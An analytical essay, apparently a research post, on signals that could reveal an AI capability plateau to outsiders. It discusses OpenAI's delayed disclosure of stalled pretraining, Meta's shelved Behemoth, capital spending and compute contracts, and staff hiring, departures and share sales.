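Altman's claim held for OpenAI's models as a whole. Between GPT-4o and o3, ECI rose by 22 points in 11 months on the scores Lorica compared, or by 20 using the o3 score on Epoch AI's own list. Loss hardly moved, and much of the gain came from RL. OpenAI had released o1, an early reasoning model, two months before Altman's post and announced o3 five weeks after it, so he almost certainly knew how well the new method was working.

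In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger points out that OpenAI's models accounted for the acceleration in the best ECI scores that came with reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025. So in November 2024, OpenAI's models were improving faster than Anthropic's, even though OpenAI had the flatter loss curve.

Kaplan describes the same thing at Anthropic. Techkoll reports that large-scale RL produced big gains on ECI and almost no change in loss. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching break in ECI. In an informal note in December, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem. On their account, a model that gets better at this can gain on benchmarks while its loss stays the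 same, and OpenAI's balance between this kind of progress and lower loss has changed over time. If they are right, outsiders who had seen OpenAI's loss figures in 2025 could have drawn the wrong conclusion about its models.

But RL may not make up for stalled pretraining indefinitely. Ivanov found that the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models rose by about 6.9 points a year for a given base-model loss, against 13.3 points a year for the best of these models overall. Progress outside pretraining therefore accounted for about half of the gains, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the strongest closed models. If it does, a permanent halt in pretraining gains would roughly halve the speed of progress. That would count as a capability plateau if it lasted, although "there is no wall" would still be true in the sense that models were improving.

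The post would have been just as easy to write if RL had been failing too, so it gave readers little reason to believe it, though those it reassured turned out to be right. OpenAI's announcement of o3 was much better evidence because it included test results and named a model that the company then released.

### Who told outsiders, and when

The disclosure lag starts when managers begin to act on the bad news. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI finished an initial round of Orion's training in September 2024, and The Information reported in November that OpenAI had already set up a team to find ways around the shortage of new training data. September 2024 is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it could be off by a few months.

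| Date | Source | What outsiders learned | Months since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Unnamed insiders, through the press | Orion was a smaller advance than hoped | 2 |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Orion would be GPT-4.5, and would not lead benchmarks | 5 |
| November 2025 | SemiAnalysis | No successful, widely deployed full-scale run since GPT-4o | 14 |
| December 2025 | Mark Chen of OpenAI | Pretraining had weakened while OpenAI concentrated on reasoning | 15 |
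| April 2026 | Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI | Progress had been "surprisingly slow" | 19 |
| November 2026 | Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI | The loss of 13 public models | 26 |

Outsiders learned from leaks within about two months that something was wrong, but OpenAI took about 15 months to say so plainly and 26 to publish the numbers. It announced o3 in December 2024, months before releasing it. OpenAI thus disclosed good news about its training much faster than bad news, similar to what Kothari and colleagues found for earnings and dividends.

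The 15 months may overstate the delay. A single disappointing model in September 2024 was not yet a two-year failure, and OpenAI's managers could reasonably have expected the next run to go better. By Chen's account, the rebuilding began around the middle of 2025. Counting from there, the company took about six months to admit the problem and 17 to publish figures. Even six months, the most generous estimate of the delay, is about as long as the seven months outsiders might need to spot a general slowdown themselves.

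Public measures would not have revealed the pretraining slowdown, because ECI and the time horizon kept improving as pretraining stalled. Outsiders depended on leaks, on inference from GPT-4.5's price and withdrawal, and on analysts with good contacts. The leaks about Orion turned out to be broadly accurate, but they did not show whether scaling had failed in principle, OpenAI had made mistakes, or the company had found a better use for its computing power. Raschka and gw were still arguing about that after OpenAI published the numbers.

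The reasons for the company's admissions are uncertain. Chen spoke about two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro came out and days after SemiAnalysis had published its claim, when the company had less to gain from staying silent. Pachocki gave a different reason for publishing the record. He wanted developers to agree on common limits tied to loss, and wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. He may well have meant it, but publishing was also much easier in November 2026 than it would have been a year earlier, when the chart would have ended with GPT-5 and the curve would have looked nearly flat.

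Anthropic followed 12 days later, four days after Mowshowitz publicly urged it to. Its loss was also falling, so neither company has yet published such a record during a period of poor results.

### Meta's Behemoth

The period of doubt about Meta's largest Llama 4 model was much shorter. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two smaller models and previewed the largest, Behemoth, which was still in training and had nearly two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Meta said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and mathematics tests.

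Forty days later The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth. Its internal target had been April, then June, and was now autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and some staff doubted that its gains over earlier versions justified a release. Meta's shares fell by more than 2% that day. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that the company's new AI leaders were discussing whether to abandon it. Meta has never released it.

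Meta published the flattering test results and left the press to report the rest. But because Meta had named Behemoth and given its size, anyone could ask in May where it was, which outsiders could not do for a training run that OpenAI had never announced. Meta had not publicly promised a date, so the delay alone was weak evidence until the Journal's sources explained it.

Meta also had no other progress to hide the disappointment. In the spring of 2025 it had no competitive reasoning model, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all releasing strong models, so a reader could infer that the trouble was specific to Meta and affected its best work. OpenAI's customers kept getting better models because of gains from RL, so few of them had any reason to ask about pretraining. A developer whose progress had stopped altogether would look more like Meta than like OpenAI, because a promised or expected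 model would fail to appear. If it had announced nothing in advance, outsiders would again have to learn of the problem from its staff.

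## Capital spending as a sign of slowing progress

Capital spending should be harder to embellish than a chief executive's remarks, because listed companies must report what they spend. A developer that expected its next models to be little better than its current ones would also have less reason to pay for the computing power to train them. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on assets that last several years, here mostly data centres, chips and power equipment. But the capex reported in any quarter mostly follows from decisions that managers made a year or more earlier, often at companies that train no frontier models. Much of it would make sense even if models stopped improving.

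### Who spends, and how far ahead

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which do much of the visible spending, spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Only some of this pays for frontier training. Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing to many kinds of customers, accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion. Google buys chips for its own models and for customers such as Anthropic, and its published capital spending does not separate the two.

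Anthropic's own capital spending is tiny compared with its lease commitments. According to its prospectus, as cited in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Developers and landlords put up the buildings, and they can borrow to do so because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. Other companies own some of the chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion.

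A data centre project starts with land and power, followed by the building and then the chips. Some of Anthropic's power and building contracts run for 20 years, while its chip leases with Broadcom last five. The company arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. It says its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Chips are also the larger expense. At Google, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and data centres the other 35%. So a developer that learned of a plateau could leave its building plans unchanged and order fewer chips.

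Even then, spending would respond slowly. Suppose a company pays for chips 15 months after ordering them, and its orders have been doubling every year. If it learns of a plateau today and freezes its orders at their current level, its spending will still more than double over the next 15 months as it pays for orders placed before the freeze. Outsiders watching METR's time horizons might spot the plateau after about seven months.

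Companies' investment plans change before their spending does. The economist Owen Lamont found in 2000 that the plans American companies reported to a government survey explained more than three-quarters of the variation in the following year's growth in total investment. For AI, the equivalents are the yearly guidance that cloud companies give investors and the new contracts that developers sign. In October 2026, the cloud companies' early hints about 2027 spending all pointed to further increases.

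### Training or serving customers

Demand for existing models could support capex during a plateau, so it matters how much computing goes to customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026 and the same $9.7 billion for research computing that Garfinkle reported, which would make research about 80% of the total. But Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure expense at $8.9 billion, so the $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from $8.9 billion leaves $6.5 billion, or about 73% of the expense, and some of that may have gone to serving free users. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was similar, with research taking about $5 billion of the $7 billion spent on computing.

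A developer's need for computing thus depends heavily on research, and a plateau ought to affect it. But the same chips can usually train a model or run it for customers. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it has always had less computing than customers wanted. If a method stopped working, the company could use those chips to serve paying customers without cancelling any contracts, and its suppliers' capital spending would not change.

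The split between research and other computing in a listed developer's accounts might therefore be more informative than the total. It would still be ambiguous, because research's share of computing falls whenever sales grow faster than research does. Anthropic's spending on computing fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, while its models were improving quickly.

### Why spending could continue through a plateau

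Some of the money is already committed. Estimates of Anthropic's total differ because they count different things. Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion based on the October prospectus, Kahn put it at up to $750 billion using the same document, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and it later added about $245 billion of obligations. These categories overlap, so adding them would count some contracts twice.

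Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November settled the total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and half of the total only after 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion, so those 12 months of payments would take roughly a year of revenue at that rate. If its next model disappointed, the company would still owe the money, and its yearly payments would still be rising.

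Fear of rivals also keeps companies building when they suspect a plateau. Google's Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Suppose that continuing to build would waste $10 billion if the plateau is real, and that stopping would lose $40 billion of business to competitors if it isn't. Stopping is the better choice only if managers are more than 80% sure the plateau is real, so they would go on building for months while the evidence came in, without wanting to mislead anyone.

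The calculation is different for a company that could go bankrupt. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that buying too little computing could send customers to competitors, but buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. If so, it could keep its commitments through a modest slowdown and would not need to cut them unless things went very badly.

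Suppliers also have reasons to support a struggling customer. Between 2023 and 2025 Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, one of its largest cloud customers. It has also offered Anthropic credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing. In the first quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion, mostly from its Anthropic stake. In 2025 OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, which has also invested in it. Critics call this circular financing, because part of the money a supplier invests comes back as sales.

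Circular financing can hide a plateau for a while, because a supplier that owns part of its customer would lose both sales and value on its stake if the customer cut back. It also makes the signals less independent. An outsider who saw Amazon's capex, Anthropic's commitments and Anthropic's funding all rise might see three separate signs of confidence in future models, even though all three largely reflected Amazon's judgement.

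### What different contracts reveal

Anthropic's contracts commit it for periods ranging from a few months to 20 years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums Anthropic owes the large cloud companies even if it leaves the capacity unused. Cape Fear Advisors found the terms of two smaller deals in the suppliers' filings.

| Supplier | What Anthropic owes | How it could get out | What the contract shows |
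|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice | Whether Anthropic still wants the computing now |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | If Microsoft is in breach, or for capacity it has not delivered | Little, unless Anthropic cancels late capacity that it could have waited for |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less | Expected demand at signing |
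| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach; otherwise pays the difference | Expected demand at signing |
| TeraWulf | A 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts | Long-term lease | Expected demand over decades |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the value of the SpaceX contract if it runs its full term. Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice, so it is only committed to paying about $3.75 billion at any time. Signing was therefore weak evidence of its long-term expectations. But Anthropic decides every month whether to keep the contract, and if it cancelled, SpaceX would probably have to tell investors, because it is a listed company and would be losing $15 billion a year in revenue.

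If Anthropic cancelled its computing contract with SpaceX, that would be a better sign of weak sales than of a plateau. Anthropic uses the computing mainly to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX could also end the contract itself if it wanted the chips for its own Grok models. Its decision to rent them out is ambiguous too. SpaceX described the deal as a way to make money from unused capacity, which might suggest that it had run short of worthwhile training runs, but it had also just moved its training to a newer site, where it was training Grok 5.

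Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner turning to AI, commits it for far longer than its agreement with SpaceX, so the lease is better evidence of what Anthropic believed in July 2026. Reuters reported that month that TeraWulf expected the lease to bring in about $19 billion. The first capacity is due in the second half of 2027. But the lease is evidence about demand, since a company that expected to sell today's models to many more people for 20 years would also need the building. Anthropic has no regular decisions to make about the lease, so outsiders will learn little more from it unless the company tries to renegotiate.

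Many contracts let a customer leave if the supplier is late, which gives a developer an innocent reason to cut spending. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that Google could cancel its deal with SpaceX, or take fewer chips at a lower fee, if SpaceX missed a delivery date in September. A customer with doubts about its models could use such a clause, and outsiders would see only the late delivery.

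Outsiders may not see changes to the largest contracts. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 American securities filings in 2026 that named Anthropic before it published its prospectus, none of them written by Anthropic. Its two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared in those companies' filings only as part of a total. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced a deal reported at $6.8 billion in a press release but not in its filings, and Broadcom's filing identified the recipient of its $29 billion guarantee only as "a customer". Anthropic must now report its total obligations itself at least once a quarter, which will make a large reduction easier to notice.

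### The telecoms boom

Investment has outlasted a slowdown before. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies spent heavily on fibre-optic networks, partly because of a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko found that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate and about 16-fold at the rate Odlyzko found.

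The claim may once have been accurate. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, thinks traffic might have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996. Growth then slowed sharply, but companies kept building. Network providers would not release their traffic data, and the true growth rate took about five years to come out. Outsiders would face a similar situation in an AI plateau, where insiders have the figures, a growth rate that was once roughly right is now badly wrong, and capital spending continues. WorldCom, which owned the network provider UUNet, went bankrupt in July 2002.

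The spending also helped the mistake persist. In *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) explained that the executives most associated with the claim had mostly meant UUNet's capacity, which was growing very fast. Other people repeated it as a fact about traffic, and Odlyzko traced one version to a US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998. Investors in AI could make a similar mistake by treating gigawatts of planned data centres as evidence that models, or demand for them, will keep growing at the same pace.

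But nobody outside the telecoms companies could measure total traffic, while anyone can test a released AI model. A false belief about capabilities should therefore last months rather than years. A false belief about future demand for AI could last much longer, as false beliefs about demand did in telecoms.

### What corporate investment predicts

Studies of ordinary companies suggest that high investment is not very reassuring. *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (Titman, Wei and Xie, 2004) compared each American company's capex, as a share of its sales, with its own average over the previous three years. Shares in the companies whose ratio had risen most later did worse than shares in similar companies. The effect was stronger for companies with plenty of cash flow and little debt, whose managers are freer to overspend, and it disappeared in years when hostile takeovers were common.

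The cloud companies were cash-rich when the AI boom began, but are less so now. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. As they come to depend more on lenders, the lenders may halt their spending sooner, whether or not models are still improving.

Arif and Lee (2014), in *Aggregate Investment and Investor Sentiment*, found a similar pattern in total investment across companies. Investment peaks when investors are optimistic, and then earnings disappoint and economic growth slows. McConnell and Muscarella (1985) found that industrial companies' share prices rose when they announced higher capex plans and fell when they announced lower ones. So investors treat a cut as bad news, but an investment boom doesn't guarantee good results later. None of these studies measured technical progress,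 so they are relevant to a plateau only through its effect on profits, which might take years to appear.

### Microsoft's cancelled leases

On 21 February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled American data-centre leases totalling "a couple of hundred" megawatts, was turning fewer preliminary agreements into leases, and was moving some of its planned foreign spending to the United States. Vlastelica and Purnell (2025) reported the note three days later in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*. Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases* treated it as a further sign that the industry was nervous about its bet on AI.

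Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas but still planned to spend over $80 billion that financial year. In March, TD Cowen raised its estimate of abandoned projects to as much as two gigawatts. Microsoft repeated its February statement word for word, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen* (2025). Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, had called the February cancellations business as usual because Microsoft had never officially signed many of the leases.

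Klein was closer to the truth. Microsoft spent about $88 billion in the year to June 2025 and now expects to spend $170 billion in 2026. TD Cowen attributed the March cuts to Microsoft's decision not to provide more computing for OpenAI's training. That work had mostly moved to other companies. OpenAI had announced in January that it would build data centres with other partners, including Oracle, and Google and Meta took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*.

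The reports came during the years when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat, so an outsider who took them as a sign of trouble with pretraining would have been right that there was trouble. But the leases were poor evidence of it, because OpenAI was seeking more computing at the time. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, so anyone who judged OpenAI's pretraining by its spending would have missed the problem.

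### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

AI shares had already fallen at the end of October 2026 over the cost of AI and doubts about whether it would pay off. On 5 November they fell much further. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4%, erasing about $2.3 trillion in market value. Nvidia lost 9.3% and AMD 17.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent lost between 2% and 4%.

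Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) identifies the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections as the immediate cause of the fall in tech stocks. Investors feared it would delay data centres, which many communities oppose. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity expected for 2028 at risk. Interest rates had also risen, and insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had become much more expensive.

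Models were improving rapidly at the time, as both OpenAI's pretraining loss and METR's time horizons showed. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026), who invests in young AI companies, thought that capex had reached unsustainable levels, partly because of circular deals, but that capabilities were "jumping upwards". Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Slowing Down*, had argued in June that the industry would need at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive, and that lenders would struggle to finance its data centres. Zitron may yet be right about the finances, but the title would have been wrong as a forecast of model progress over the following five months.

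### False alarms and missed plateaus

A fall in actual or planned capex would usually be a false alarm. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Elections, interest rates or a change of supplier can have the same effect. Suppose that at least one of the four big spenders lowers its guidance in 20% of years when progress continues, and in 30% of years when a plateau has just begun. If the chance of a plateau was 10% beforehand, as in earlier examples, a cut would raise it to 14%, and a year without a cut would lower it to 9%.

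By the second year of a plateau, spending commitments would have begun to run out and managers would be more confident in the evidence. If the chance of a cut in capital spending then rose to 80%, seeing one would raise the probability of a plateau from 10% to about 31%. But measurements by METR and Epoch AI would probably have shown the slowdown long before, so the 10% starting estimate would be out of date.

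A cut in capital spending would be stronger evidence of slowing progress if it fell on chips rather than buildings, if the developer also shifted computing from research to customers, and if suppliers were delivering on time and loans were easy to get. Several developers would also have to cut spending at about the same time. If only one had reached a plateau, its rivals might take the capacity it gave up, as Google and Meta did with Microsoft's, and total capital spending would hardly change.

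## Hiring, departures and share sales by staff

Managers decide what a developer announces and which contracts it signs, but the researchers who first see a weak training run decide for themselves whether to leave or sell their shares. If enough of them acted on what they knew, outsiders might notice a plateau before anyone disclosed it.

### What staff decisions have predicted at other companies

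*Information dispersion across employees and stock returns* (Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu, 2021) used the CVs of people at listed companies to track when staff joined and left. Movements of rank-and-file employees predicted whether a company's shares would later do better or worse than their risk would suggest. In an earlier version, *Employees and stock returns* (2018), the result came mainly from scientists, engineers and middle managers, and companies that lost more staff later had higher operating expenses and lower earnings per share. Departures can cause such problems as well as predict them, because replacing engineers is expensive. *Information of employee decisions and stock returns in the Korean stock market* (Bae and Kang, 2023) found a similar pattern in South Korea's monthly pension records.

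Staff can also reveal what they expect of their employer when they trade its shares. A share option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Someone who exercises one early gives up the chance to wait, so many early exercises may mean staff expect the price to fall. Huddart and Lang (2003), in *Information distribution within firms*, studied more than 50,000 employees at seven companies. Shares returned 10% more over the next six months when few staff had exercised their options than when many had. Junior employees' decisions predicted returns at least as well as senior employees' did, though the study did not identify what any of them knew.

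Babenko and Sen's *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (2016) examines plans through which staff buy their employer's shares. The quarter of companies whose staff bought most did 10% better over the following year than the quarter whose staff bought least. The sums were small, about $1,630 per employee a year according to NCEO's *New Research on ESPPs*.

These averages are of little use for predicting how a single company will do. If a typical share's yearly return varies by about 40 percentage points around its average, a company from Babenko and Sen's top group would beat one from the bottom group only about 57% of the time. Investors also care about much more than technical progress.

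Employees' online comments may be more useful for detecting bad news. *What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2019) found that employees' outlook for their company, as posted on a social media platform, predicted bad news better than good. It also predicted returns at companies that attract less attention from analysts and investors, but this may not apply to frontier developers, which attract a great deal.

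### What job advertisements show

Companies decide how fast to hire, and faster hiring can go with lower returns for shareholders. Belo, Lin and Bazdresch (2014), in *Labor Hiring, Investment, and Stock Return Predictability in the Cross Section*, found that a hiring rate 10 percentage points higher went with an annual risk premium (the extra return investors expect for bearing risk) 1.5 points lower. They argue that fast-growing companies have high recruitment and training costs, so they gain most when those costs fall, which makes their shares less risky. On this account, the lower return is not evidence of overhiring or coming bad news.

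Hiring is expensive, but advertising a job costs almost nothing. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that developers were advertising in early March 2026.

| Share of advertised jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
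| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The change in job adverts doesn't necessarily mean that both companies had turned from improving their models to selling them, because the share of other jobs can fall without any being cut. If Anthropic had advertised 17 sales jobs and 83 others, it could have raised the sales share to 31% by adding 20 sales jobs and keeping the other 83. Much of the growth was in technical staff who help customers use AI, which fits a company whose products can do more than its customers know how to use.

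A personal newsletter, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, counted seven research vacancies at OpenAI and raised the possibility that fundamental research there was "done enough". OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 are evidence against this.

The kinds of research jobs a developer advertises might be more informative than the number. Anthropic was advertising for people to build RL environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. A developer would want more of these people if its pretraining had stalled, but also if its RL was going unusually well. OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips. Chips take years to develop, so these openings suggest that OpenAI expected to need a lot of computing for years, though it might have needed it to serve customers rather than train models.

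Counts of job advertisements are unreliable. RocketList's *The AI Hiring Index* found 952 vacancies at OpenAI in July 2026, while gentic.news, another job tracker, listed 294 at about the same time. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. A developer that wanted to look healthy could leave its advertisements up after it stopped hiring.

AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, so a developer's research headcount is a poorer guide to how much research it does than it used to be. If Anthropic's plan for AI to improve its successors works, the company might hire fewer researchers because its models are getting better. A fall in research hiring could therefore accompany either a plateau or an acceleration.

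### Departures and pay

On 25 September 2024 OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, announced that she was leaving. Its chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice-president of research, Barret Zoph, left the same day. That month OpenAI also finished its first round of training Orion, with disappointing results. The press reported the problems with pretraining two months later, so an outsider who had treated the departures as a sign of technical trouble would have been right about pretraining before the news came out.

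OpenAI had released o1 two weeks before Murati and Zoph left, and its models were about to improve quickly. The company was also planning to restructure as a for-profit business, less than a year after its board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman. Murati later founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab, which Zoph joined and which raised about $2 billion in 2025. Ambition, money and internal politics could each explain the departures without any bad news from training.

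Some researchers leave over principle. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to products. More researchers who fear that AI is advancing too fast might leave when progress speeds up.

Outsiders can avoid reading too much into a single day by counting departures over several months. Suppose a developer normally loses four researchers a month. If they leave independently of one another, eight or more will go in about one month in 20 by chance. An outsider who watched for a year would have almost an even chance of seeing such a month. Losing 24 in three months, twice the usual number, would happen by chance less than once in 500 three-month periods. Outsiders could therefore detect a real change in about three months, sooner than a plateau would show in METR's time horizons. But colleagues often leave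 together, which makes large numbers more common, and outsiders could not tell from the count why they had left.

Where departing staff go would help show whether one developer or the whole industry had slowed. If only one developer had slowed, its researchers would have good reason to join a rival that was still improving. If the whole industry had slowed, more of them might move to companies that build products on existing models, or leave AI altogether. Outsiders could track these moves through CVs, as Agrawal and colleagues did, although people can take months to update them.

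Pay offers cost a company more than job advertisements, and Meta made some of the largest in 2025. In June it invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. By August, Meta had recruited more than 50 researchers and engineers.

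Meta's hiring spree began about a month after the news of Behemoth's delay and was therefore a response to Meta's own disappointing progress. The offers were also evidence against an industry-wide plateau, because Meta would have had little reason to pay so much for people who knew OpenAI's and Google's methods if those methods had stopped working too.

In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had frozen hiring in its AI division. The company called this basic organisational planning. Meta had just hired dozens of highly paid people and needed to decide whom they would work for. In October it cut about 600 AI jobs while continuing to recruit for its most important model team. The best models kept improving, so the freeze was not a sign that AI progress was ending.

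### Share sales before a listing

Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it, often through a tender offer, in which investors agree to buy up to a certain amount at a fixed price. Outsiders sometimes learn how much staff chose to sell. Inshorts' *Anthropic allows employees to sell shares at $350 billion valuation* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic lined up buyers for $5 billion to $6 billion of shares. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation* reports that staff sold less than investors wanted to buy because many preferred to wait for the IPO.

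The staff did well to wait before selling. The IPO in November valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than four times its earlier valuation, though the price of each share rose by less because the company had issued new ones. The staff may have known that the next models were good, or just expected an IPO to raise the price.

In October 2025, OpenAI's staff also sold less stock than the company allowed, about $6.6 billion of an authorised $10.3 billion, at a valuation of $500 billion. The company's pretraining had stalled, but staff had little reason to sell over a slowdown that was limited to one part of development and that customers could not see.

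Investors also trade private shares with each other, but demand for those shares is a poor guide to model quality. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's shares were said to be in less demand than Anthropic's, when OpenAI's loss had just begun to fall quickly. Buyers were comparing the two companies' finances, and Anthropic's looked stronger.

### Anthropic's lock-up and first insider sales

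After an IPO, a lock-up agreement usually stops existing shareholders from selling for some months. Anthropic's agreement released shares in stages. From the first day of trading, current and former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, or 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the later dates. Between 303 million and 353 million shares, including those of outside investors, become available for sale on each of 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow on the second full trading day after the company reports its 2026 results.

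Anyone who had bad news about a model in January would have a reason to keep it quiet until after those dates. Buyers will see revenue in the annual results before the largest batch of shares can be sold, but the results need not include anything about an unreleased model.

Outsiders cannot see most of the selling. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but MarketWatch notes that this figure does not show how many came from staff. Only directors, senior executives and very large shareholders have to report their trades (Babenko and Sen, *Do non-executive employees have information?*, slides, 2010). If Huddart and Lang are right about junior staff, the public filings leave out people who know at least as much as the executives. Companies report total option exercises once a year, so outsiders could wait many months for that figure.

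Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that the seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO at $83. By 24 November the price had fallen to $81.91, and Tangermann's *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026) suggested that the founders had seen trouble coming, while accepting that nobody could determine their motives. At $74, the middle of Anthropic's advertised price range, each founder's shares would have been worth almost exactly $250 million. Each founder therefore seems to have chosen a round sum in advance, which looks more like diversification than a response to bad news.

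Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold shares later, on the open market. Rao's *SEC Form 4* (2026) shows that on 27 November Rao exercised options on 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold the shares for about $75 million. The shares sold were roughly 5% of the shares, options and stock units listed on the form. About two-thirds sold for between $90.00 and $90.05, which is consistent with an instruction from Rao to sell once the price reached $90.

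Huddart and Lang's signal hardly applies to this exercise. The option costs $1.30 to exercise and the share is worth $90, so waiting until the option expires in 2034 would save its owner almost nothing. Many early employees of AI developers hold similar options, so outsiders should watch whether they sell the shares, not when they exercise the options.

### Telling diversification from bad news

Staff would sell a lot of stock even if they had no private information. Anthropic's employees had options and stock units worth $232.5 billion at the IPO price, or about $43.9 million each on average, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Most people with that much of their wealth in one company would want to diversify, and many need cash for tax when stock units turn into shares. Employees are also quicker to sell when nearby colleagues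 are selling.

If staff sell only to diversify, sales should be steady each time shares become sellable, in every department, with each person selling a similar fraction. Suppose 80% of executives would sell at their first opportunity if progress were continuing, and 90% would if there were a plateau. Seeing one executive sell would then raise the probability of a plateau only from 10% to about 11%.

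A change in a person's usual selling pattern would be more informative. For example, an executive who normally sold 5% of a holding each quarter might sell half. If this happened in 2% of cases when progress was continuing and 10% of cases in a plateau, it would raise the probability of a plateau from 10% to about 36%. The probability would rise further if people working on training sold much more of their shares than sales staff did, but outsiders would need leaked records to see that.

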